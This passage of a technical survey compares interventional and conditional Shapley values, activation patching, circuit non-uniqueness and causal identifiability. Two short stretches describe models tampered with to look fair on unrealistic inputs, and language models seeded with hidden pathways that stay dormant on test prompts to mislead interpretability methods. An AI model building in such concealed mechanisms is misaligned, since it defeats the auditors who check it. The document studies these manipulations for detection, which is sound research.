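Their experiments add less support than their argument does. In one, they chose four of 561 smartphone sensor measurements at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared the interventional and conditional scores with the correct attribution, repeating this 1,000 times. The interventional scores had smaller errors. But they defined the correct attribution as each feature's weight times its difference from the average, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. The experiments therefore measure how much the two versions differ, and the conditional scores could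 not have had smaller errors.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular model works should use interventional values, while someone who wants to learn about the process behind the data may do better with conditional ones. The paper gives one experiment for each purpose.

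For the first, they trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores and then set the top features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because the model was linear on the scale they measured and an interventional score measures the effect of setting an input to its average. The test does not show that real applicants would benefit from following the scores, because the simulated applicants changed one entry at a time and nothing else about their finances changed in response.

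In the second experiment, the researchers took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. A Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group, and these are not always the ones used to simulate the response. The genes it drops get interventional scores of zero. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group, and ranking the genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores.

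The advantage came from sharing credit among correlated features, which an elastic net can also do. This linear model spreads weight over correlated features during training, and it did about as well with interventional scores. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. The simulation was also an easier test than real biology, because no unmeasured factor affected both the genes and the drug response. If one did, a gene with no effect on the response could rank high under either method.

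Conditional scores show how well the features in the data predict the outcome. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, showed that if a model's predictions are as good as the features allow, $v_{\text{cond}}(T)$ is the best possible forecast of the outcome from the features in $T$ alone. In the loan example, for the applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, the conditional value of knowing only the salary is 21,750, the same forecast that the lender gets by deleting the balance and retraining.

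Frye and colleagues checked the result on a survey of drug use. They trained one random forest to predict LSD use from ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. Shapley values based on the accuracy of the retrained forests matched the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. Conditional values can therefore show, without retraining, whether a feature helps predict the outcome, but not why it helps.

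### Objections to both

Chen and colleagues were replying in part to Kumar and colleagues, who had found serious problems with both value functions. Kumar and colleagues object that the interventional function runs the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs, and they raise two difficulties with the conditional function.

One drawback of conditional Shapley values is that they require a separate conditional distribution for every subset of the features, which means more than a million for 20 features. The analyst has to estimate these from the data, and any errors become part of the explanation even though they have nothing to do with the model.

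The other difficulty is that the scores depend on which features the analyst chooses to list. Suppose the bank's database stores the overdraft in two identical columns. The model still uses only the missed payment. With three features, the missed payment comes first in a third of the orders and contributes 0.5. In the rest, at least one overdraft column comes before it, and it contributes only 0.1. Its score is therefore

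$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac23(0.1)\approx 0.23,$$

down from 0.30. The two overdraft columns get about 0.13 each, so together they now get more credit than the only feature the model uses. With more and more copies, the score of the missed payment would fall towards 0.10. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures just because one listed a redundant column and the other did not.

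Exact duplicates are not necessary for this to happen. In the loan example, the trade certificate has no weight in the lender's model, but holders earn 10,000 more on average. If half of all applicants hold one, and thrift and the other influences on pay follow bell curves, the scores for the rejected applicant, who has no certificate, are as follows:

| Feature | Interventional | Conditional, certificate not listed | Conditional, certificate listed |
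|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | −500 | −458 | −173 |
| Balance | −2,500 | −2,542 | −2,372 |
| Certificate | 0 | – | −455 |

With only salary and balance listed, the choice of value function hardly matters, even though the two are strongly correlated. When the certificate is added to the list, much of the salary's credit shifts to it, and its score is more than twice the salary's. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in health records of 25,535 Americans. Their model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit under the conditional value function, and the scores of the other features shrank.

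Kumar and colleagues concluded that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance, and that explanations should start from a specific use. Their objections rule out a single all-purpose score but matter less when the question is narrow. If a developer wants to know whether a model uses the certificate at all, a nonzero interventional score shows that it does, because an input that the model ignores scores zero whichever features are listed.

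### Keeping the inputs realistic

Frye and colleagues defend conditional values because they keep explanations within the range of realistic inputs, which they call the data manifold. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further until its output no longer responded to the entry for sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5 percent of cases, presumably because other entries, such as being a husband or a wife, contain much of the same information. The interventional score for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional scores of the two networks stayed similar. An auditor who relied on interventional scores would have missed that the decisions had barely changed.

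Another of their experiments tested anomaly detection. Each normal case consisted of 20 noisy readings of the same hidden switch, and in each anomalous case the first five readings showed the opposite position. A correct explanation should give those five readings the five largest scores. The interventional scores failed in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds when there was the most, while the conditional scores failed far less often. The interventional calculation combines readings from different cases, which makes them disagree, so it was comparing the real anomaly with anomalies it had created.

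These results reflect a disagreement about when two models count as the same. If the missed payment and the overdraft always occurred together, a model that used only the payment record and a model that used only the overdraft would treat every applicant alike. Conditional values give the two models identical scores, while interventional values credit only the feature that each model uses. This difference is irrelevant to judging decisions that a bank has already made, but it matters if the two signs could stop occurring together, for example because the bank stops recording every overdraft as a missed payment. The models would then refuse different people, and only the interventional scores would have shown beforehand that this could happen.

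The conditional approach requires good estimates of what the known features imply about the unknown ones. Frye and colleagues proposed training a generative model to fill in realistic values, or training a second network to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables for these estimates. Better estimates bring the scores closer to the conditional definition, but that definition gives the unused overdraft feature a score of 0.20 even when every probability is exact.

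*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposed, as a compromise, a value function that multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, objected that this explains the product and not the model. Suppose two independent features each follow a standard normal distribution and the model is $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly. The product then depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses.

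Taufiq and colleagues instead kept the interventional draws and discarded the unrealistic ones. If $Z$ is the set of realistic inputs, their value function is

$$v_{Z}(T)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_T=x_T),\,X\in Z].$$

In practice, ManifoldShap uses a classifier to judge which of the drawn inputs are realistic and averages the model's output over those. Changing the model's behaviour outside the realistic region $Z$ cannot affect the scores, which protects against models built to look fair on artificial inputs.

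This protection can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In the example with two warning signs, suppose the classifier accepts only applicants whose signs agree. If the overdraft is known and the payment record is drawn from the whole population, half of the draws pair an overdraft with no missed payment, and the method discards them. The remaining draws have a missed payment, so $v_Z$ is 1, and each sign gets a score of 0.25. The unused overdraft gets even more credit than it does under the conditional version. If the classifier accepts all four combinations, the scores return to 0.5 for the missed payment and 0 for the overdraft.

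With continuous features and a looser standard of realism, the drawback can be small. Taufiq and colleagues tested a model that used only one of two features with a correlation of 0.85. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first in 4 percent of cases, conditional values did so in more than 30 percent, and interventional values did so in none. After the researchers altered the model outside the region that held 99.9 percent of the data, interventional values ranked the wrong feature first in more than half of cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10 percent.

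They also built a classifier that judged realistic defendants in a criminal-justice dataset purely by race and unrealistic inputs by two irrelevant columns that correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first, whereas both standard versions ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. These tests support using ManifoldShap when someone may have tampered with the model. For an ordinary model, ManifoldShap's scores depend on where the analyst draws the boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs.

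### When an input intervention also describes the world

The name "interventional" refers to changing the model's inputs, not anyone's circumstances. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) prefer the name "marginal Shapley values" in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* to avoid the ambiguity. Taufiq and colleagues use "interventional" for a wider class that includes changes to the real features, with the marginal version as a special case.

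The same formula can describe changes in the world, but only under particular causal graphs. For it to give the effect of a real-world intervention on the prediction, changing some features must leave the others as they were:

$$P(X_{\bar T}\mid do(X_T=x_T))=P(X_{\bar T}).$$

This holds for every set $T$ if no feature affects another, directly or indirectly. The features may still correlate because of common causes. For the formula to also give the effect on the outcome, the model's output must equal the average outcome that would result from setting all the features to the given values. This generally fails if an unrecorded factor influences both a feature and the outcome by separate routes.

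Janzing and colleagues give a graph that meets both conditions. A hidden common cause influences three features, the features influence the outcome $Y$, and there are no other arrows. Write $m(a,b,c)$ for the average outcome among cases whose three features have the values $a$, $b$ and $c$. Setting the first feature then has the effect

$$E[Y\mid do(X_1=x_1)]=E[m(x_1,X_2,X_3)],$$

where the average on the right runs over the second and third features of the whole population. If the model has learned $m$ correctly, the right-hand side is $v_{\text{int}}(\{1\})$. A farm might come close to this. Richer farmers use more fertilizer and more irrigation, so the two correlate, but neither affects the other. If wealth affects the harvest only through fertilizer and water, and the model is accurate for every combination of them, its interventional scores also describe what fertilizer and water do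 for the harvest.

The loan example fails both conditions, because salary affects the balance, and unrecorded thrift affects both the balance and repayment.

Conditional Shapley values are no more causal than interventional ones. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) compares four causal structures that produce the same correlation between two features, with a model that uses only the second. In one, the first feature causes the second, as the season affects the temperature. In the others, the second causes the first, a hidden factor causes both, or each affects the other. Neither the interventional nor the conditional values differ between the structures, because each formula takes only the model and the distribution of the features, which are the same in all four.

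For the applicant with two warning signs, the effect of clearing the overdraft depends on the causal structure. If overdrafts cause missed payments, because the bank rejects transfers from an empty account, clearing the overdraft could change the model's prediction. If missed payments cause overdrafts through penalty fees, or if losing a job causes both, clearing the overdraft would change neither the payment record nor the prediction. The overdraft's score is 0 or 0.20 in all three cases, depending only on the value function. Heskes and colleagues propose Shapley values that also take a causal graph as input.

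### Reporting the choice

Papers from 2026 still disagree on which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* treats the conditional version as standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of Tree SHAP, the widely used method for models built from decision trees, default to the interventional version. A reader who sees only the term "SHAP values" cannot tell which version was computed.

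Sarpong and Commey therefore ask authors to name the value function, as part of a ten-item checklist that also covers the reference data, the sampling method, and the known ways the chosen method can fail. For tabular data, they recommend interventional Tree SHAP as the default, with a discussion of conditional values when the correlation between features is structural, for instance because one column is a function of another. They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

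Their sample report, for a credit-risk model with 14 features, shows that naming the value function may not be enough. It specifies interventional values, 1,000 reference cases, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. Income is part of that ratio, so this is the kind of structural link for which they recommend discussing conditional values, but the sample report gives none. An interventional draw can also pair a high income with a ratio that implies a level of debt no borrower has.

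Reporting both interventional and conditional values would help, although conditional values add estimation error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two current packages for conditional importance, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees. The version that readers find easiest is also not necessarily the most realistic. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a variant that draws each unknown feature separately, which breaks even the correlations that ordinary interventional values preserve.

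A short note could give readers what they need to interpret the scores for the applicant with two warning signs. It would explain that the scores of 0.5 and 0 are interventional, that the two signs match in 90 percent of the reference records, and that the conditional scores are 0.30 and 0.20. It would also explain that the model does not use the overdraft entry, and that the bank has not studied whether clearing an overdraft prevents missed payments.

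## Experiments on the model itself

A lender can observe what a borrower repaid on their actual salary, but never what that borrower would have repaid on a higher one. It can, however, rerun its model with only the salary changed. The model computes the same function each time, so the new salary accounts for the whole change in the forecast. Confounders don't affect this comparison, because the lender chose the new salary itself.

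Analysts can also experiment on the inside of a model. A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. Software can read any of these intermediate numbers, called activations, and overwrite them during a run. An analyst can therefore test directly whether an internal part affects the prediction.

### Changing an internal part

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model and saw its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* change from Scar to Simba. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, produced the same kind of change in three smaller models. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering it takes two steps, and the first is to work out that the main character is Simba. A language model gives every possible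 next word a score, or logit, and the experiment measures the margin, which is the logit of Scar minus the logit of Simba. It goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and record the margin, $m_0$.
2. Run it on a second question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and save the activations of a chosen set of neurons, $S$.
3. Run the first question again, but overwrite the activations of those neurons with the saved ones. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered values.
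4. Record the new margin, $m(S)$. The effect is $\Delta(S)=m_0-m(S)$.

If the effect is larger than $m_0$, the model now prefers Simba. Overwriting 12 selected neurons moved the preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

Patching replaces an activation with one copied from a chosen run. Ablation is meant to remove whatever a part contributes, so the analyst replaces the part's activation with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated prompt. In steering, the analyst strengthens a direction $v$, which is a fixed pattern of change across many neurons. Adding a multiple of $v$ to a layer's activations $h$ gives $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

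As with input features, the result depends on the replacement. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a model for the capitals of countries. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because these neurons have nearly the same activation whatever the country. The comparison with random neurons shows that the model's answer depends on the selected neurons being active, but not whether they contain information about any particular capital. The second replacement gave no sign that they do.

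*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) therefore uses two controls when patching attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. One patches the same number of heads elsewhere in the model. The other patches the same heads with values from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words. Even the Lion King result looks less specific after a similar check. Patching the 12 neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 percent of the margin, so part of the original effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

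### SHAP scores checked by intervention

Many researchers use a sparse autoencoder to look for units that are more meaningful than single neurons. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction has its own activation, which is zero for most texts. Researchers usually call these directions features and hope that each corresponds to one recognizable concept.

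In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP scores identify the features that matter to a language model. They used GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 32,768 features for one of its layers. They trained small separate models, called probes, to predict from these features' activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive. The probes were a linear model and a small neural network. The SHAP scores divided each probe's prediction among the features.

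The researchers, however, intervened on GPT-2 itself, because they wanted to learn about the language model and not the probe. They set a feature's activation to zero or increased it, translated the result back into the layer's activations and ran the remaining layers. They then measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". Because the interventions didn't test the probe, weak agreement doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed it. The probe may use the features differently from GPT-2.

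In the main test, they increased each of 116 features in turn and compared the effects with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score | Agreement with size of effect | Agreement with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
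| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The SHAP scores had a modest relationship with the size of the effects and none that the test could detect with their direction. For the linear probe, the second result was almost guaranteed. The average score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j=w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $\bar x_j$ its average activation in the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ its average in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to a coin toss. The averaged scores would have failed to predict the direction even if GPT-2 had used the features exactly as the probe did.

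Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but they did not agree much better with the effects of ablation. Among the features active in a sentence, their correlation with the direction of the effect averaged 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The correlations with the size of the effect were 0.20 and 0.08.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, a feature whose activation had changed outranked an unchanged one by score 79 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52 percent. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The formula for the scores may be another reason. Most features are inactive most of the time, so their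 averages are close to zero, and a feature that the deletion switched off also gets a score close to zero.

SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural-network probe. Similar rankings from several attribution methods are therefore weak evidence that the rankings are causally right. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. Its modest correlations are also fragile, since none of the tests on ten random draws of 20 features remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

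### Which evidence supports which claim

Researchers can still draw too strong a conclusion from a successful intervention. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung generally does not settle a question on a higher one. The paper's main example is refusal, when a language model declines a harmful request.

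| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Certain activations predict refusal | One can read off from this layer whether the model will refuse | This layer produces the refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
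| For one request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work for other requests |

The paper also warns that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic for the narrowest kind of counterfactual, where the prompt and the replacement activations are both specified, because rerunning the network shows what it would have done. It is harder to know what the replacement means, for example whether an edit that restores refusal is equivalent to the model having recognized the request as harmful.

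In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether an attention head in a Qwen model carries the instruction to add or subtract clock times. Zeroing five heads damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times much more than its other skills. Their activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring the most important head's activations on the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then moved that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activations came from another subtraction prompt. The head therefore seems to carry general context rather than an instruction to add, although the earlier results could easily be mistaken for evidence of one.

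Overstatement appears to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that 54 percent used language that could suggest more than the method supported, or 47 percent if conventional phrases are read charitably. Both figures are rough because language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately. The coding scheme also counts "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, although Joshi and colleagues elsewhere describe uniqueness as a separate problem that can arise on any rung.

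### Backup parts and unnatural states

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant if another part compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. If ablating it lowers the model's logit difference by only 0.2, later parts have made up for the other 0.3. This resembles the earlier model that predicts refusal if either of two warning signs is present, except that here the second part may become active only because of the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that such compensation is usually incomplete. They cite a study in which it made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the ablated part's effect was still detectable but looked much weaker than it was.

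An intervention can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching separate coordinates will eventually produce such a state for almost any shape that the natural states form. Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Copying the first neuron's activation from a run at (1, 0) into a run at (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. Shuffling a column of data can similarly create impossible records, such as pregnant men. Resampling keeps each activation realistic, which is why *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) prefers it to replacing activations with zeros or averages, but it can still combine activations that never occur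 together.

Some unnatural states are harmless because the later layers ignore their unusual features. Others activate a pathway that real inputs never use, so the experiment produces the expected answer by the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then used an optimization method that searches for a direction whose replacement changes the model's answer as intended. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway accounted for most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes.

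Those models had been deliberately sabotaged. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with about 30 percent on a grammar task when the researchers barred the search from the direction that carried the information. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Measuring how far the altered state was from natural ones did not help much. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through planted pathways.

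### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if these problems do not arise and an internal explanation passes every test, another explanation may pass them too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit, meaning a subset of the model's parts, by ablating everything else and checking whether the output stays the same. In this model, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$.

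More experiments can settle this case. If the input is 0 and the analyst sets $B$ to 1, the full model outputs 1, but a circuit with only $A$ outputs 0. The same test on $A$ rules out the circuit with only $B$. Only the circuit with both parts matches the model under all such changes.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests make explanations identifiable, meaning that only one explanation can pass the tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, the same rule as in the earlier fraud check. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Explaining how the network works means identifying which method it uses and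 where.

The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them followed the rule perfectly on their own. Each of these circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations, where an interpretation assigns each neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. They tried two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. This result is more troubling than the first because these explanations had not only reproduced the output but also passed tests by intervention.

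Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, but only up to about four rules.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the practical problem. The 85 circuits include all that work, not only the smallest, so some may differ only in parts that do nothing. A rule with two binary inputs also provides very few cases that could rule out an explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

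The evidence so far suggests that experiments on a model can still leave more than one explanation for its behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's answer. The full group changed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs were much more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer.

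How much this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need a unique explanation, since any circuit that works will do. But a developer who disables a circuit to remove a dangerous ability needs to be sure that no second circuit also produces it. It also matters whether the alternative circuits differ in function. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits from different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable, so they cannot all be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism.

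### When the feature is a concept

All these experiments change a number that the analyst can locate. Often, though, the question is about a concept, such as whether a bird's wing pattern affects how a network classifies a photograph. The network's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel represents the wing pattern. Covering the wing would also hide its shape and size, so the experiment would not isolate the effect of the pattern.

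*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) proposes learning the answer from observational data instead. The method starts with a collection of images, a list of the concepts in each one and the network's predictions. An algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference) looks for a causal graph that connects the concepts and the prediction. It begins by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link if the two are independent when some set of the other variables is held fixed. The remaining pattern of dependence can sometimes show which way a link points or whether it comes from an unrecorded common cause. The only causal knowledge Sani and colleagues add in advance is that a prediction cannot affect what is in the image.

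A link between a concept and the prediction means either that the concept causes the prediction, that an unrecorded common cause connects them, or that the concept may be a cause but confounding remains possible. Here, "cause" means that changing the concept in the image would change the prediction.

Their simulation shows how this can work without an experiment. They generated 5,000 images containing vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label that a network learned to predict. Rectangles were more common in images with circles or horizontal bars, so they correlated with the label without affecting it. The researchers then left circles off the list of concepts, as an expert might.

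FCI still ruled out rectangles as a cause of the prediction. Once vertical bars are held fixed, horizontal bars are unrelated to the prediction. If rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would be related to it through them. When rectangles are also held fixed, a relationship appears because a rectangle is a collider. An image with a rectangle but no horizontal bar is more likely to contain a circle. FCI therefore correctly inferred that an unrecorded common cause linked rectangles to the prediction. It marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

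The real applications are harder to judge. Sani and colleagues repeated the FCI analysis on resampled data to see which results were stable. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87 percent accuracy, FCI most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as possible causes of the predictions. SHAP highlighted pixels on the bird, which could not distinguish the shape of a wing from its pattern. For a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most stable candidates were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lungs. The researchers found these results plausible but said that they had no expertise in birds or lungs.

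The X-ray data give a particular reason for caution because fluid could appear only in the images with pneumonia. There were 120 of these, and the other 119 images had radiology reports that listed no findings. A network that told the two groups apart by something else, such as the type of scanner, would also make predictions that correlated with fluid. FCI can in principle detect this kind of confounding, but its statistical tests have little power with 239 images.

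Even with unlimited data, the method depends on assumptions that an experiment on the model avoids. The concepts must capture enough of what the network responds to that they can replace the pixels, and no listed concept can fully determine another. FCI also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph's structure makes them so, never because effects happen to cancel. The fraud check violates this assumption if half of applicants tick each box and the two choices are independent. The check then flags half of those who tick the first box and half of those who don't, so FCI would delete the link between that box and the output, even though changing the box always changes the output.

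The approach needs only a model's predictions, so outsiders can use it to audit a system they cannot run. If they can run it, editing the image gives more direct evidence. Sani and colleagues describe an image of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which Google's labelling service tagged as a gun. After someone crudely lightened the skin, the label changed to "monocular". Sani and colleagues suggest using image generators to make such edits realistic. For example, adding fluid to the lungs in an X-ray would also change whatever the fluid affects in the picture and leave everything else alone. Making that edit correctly requires knowing what fluid in the lungs affects, which is a causal question about the body rather than the network.

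## Why observational data leave causes open

Rerunning a network cannot show what fluid in the lungs does to a patient. The evidence for that is usually observational data, which record what happened without anyone setting the variables by experiment. Even with only two variables and an unlimited number of cases, such data can fail to show what causes what.

### Three worlds with the same data

Suppose that two variables, $X$ and $Y$, have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) joint distribution. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A developer trains a model to predict $Y$ from $X$. At least three different worlds could have produced the records:

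- **X causes Y.** $X$ := noise with variance 1, and $Y$ := $0.6X$ + noise with variance 0.64.
- **Y causes X.** $Y$ := noise with variance 1, and $X$ := $0.6Y$ + noise with variance 0.64.
- **A hidden variable causes both.** $H$ := noise with variance 1, $X$ := $\sqrt{0.6}\,H$ + noise with variance 0.4, and $Y$ := $\sqrt{0.6}\,H$ + separate noise with variance 0.4.

If $X$ causes $Y$, the variance of $Y$ is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and its covariance with $X$ is 0.6. If $Y$ causes $X$, the same calculation applies with the variables swapped. With the hidden cause, each variance is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the covariance is again 0.6. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so every probability is the same in all three cases. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) states more generally that with Gaussian noise, the covariances contain everything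 one could learn from observing the variables.

The best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is therefore $0.6X$ in every world, with a mean squared error of 0.64. For a case with $X = 2$, the prediction is 1.2, and the Shapley value of $X$ is also 1.2 because the average prediction is zero.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of Y | 0.6X | 0.6X | 0.6X |
| Effect on the prediction of raising the input by 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
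| Effect on Y of raising X by 1 in the world | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from the equations. Setting $X$ replaces only the equation for $X$, and the equation for $Y$ contains $X$ only in the first world. In the other two worlds, raising $X$ would still raise the prediction but not $Y$, so the prediction would be too high.

The reversed equation is not an approximation. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) shows that if $Y=\phi X+N$ with Gaussian $X$ and independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then $X$ also equals $\tilde\phi Y$ plus noise that is independent of $Y$, where

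$$\tilde\phi=\frac{\phi\,\mathrm{var}(X)}{\phi^2\,\mathrm{var}(X)+\sigma^2}.$$

Here this gives 0.6/(0.36 + 0.64) = 0.6, so each direction fits the data perfectly.

The true effect need not be 0.6 or 0 either, because $X$ can affect $Y$ while a hidden variable affects both. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the slope that the data would then show. If $X$ has an effect $b$ on $Y$, and $H$ affects $X$ and $Y$ with strengths $\lambda_X$ and $\lambda_Y$, the slope is

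$$b+\lambda_X\lambda_Y\frac{\mathrm{var}(H)}{\mathrm{var}(X)}.$$

With $b=-0.4$, $\lambda_X=0.8$ and $\lambda_Y=1.25$, the slope is −0.4 + 1 = 0.6. With suitable noise, both variances are 1 and the records again look the same, but raising $X$ would now lower $Y$. If the hidden influence can be arbitrarily strong, any effect of $X$ on $Y$, positive or negative, fits these data.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

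Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that such ties are the normal case. Their theorem concerns the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

For a given structural causal model, a higher rung collapses to a lower one if every model that matches it on the lower rung also matches it on the higher one. For example, if interventions collapsed to observations, complete observational data would be enough to work out the effect of every intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, no rung collapses to a lower one.

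"Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of showing any collapse. Events with probability zero can still happen, just as a dart can land exactly on the centre line of a board. In some exceptional models, experiments do settle every counterfactual, for instance because the relationships are deterministic.

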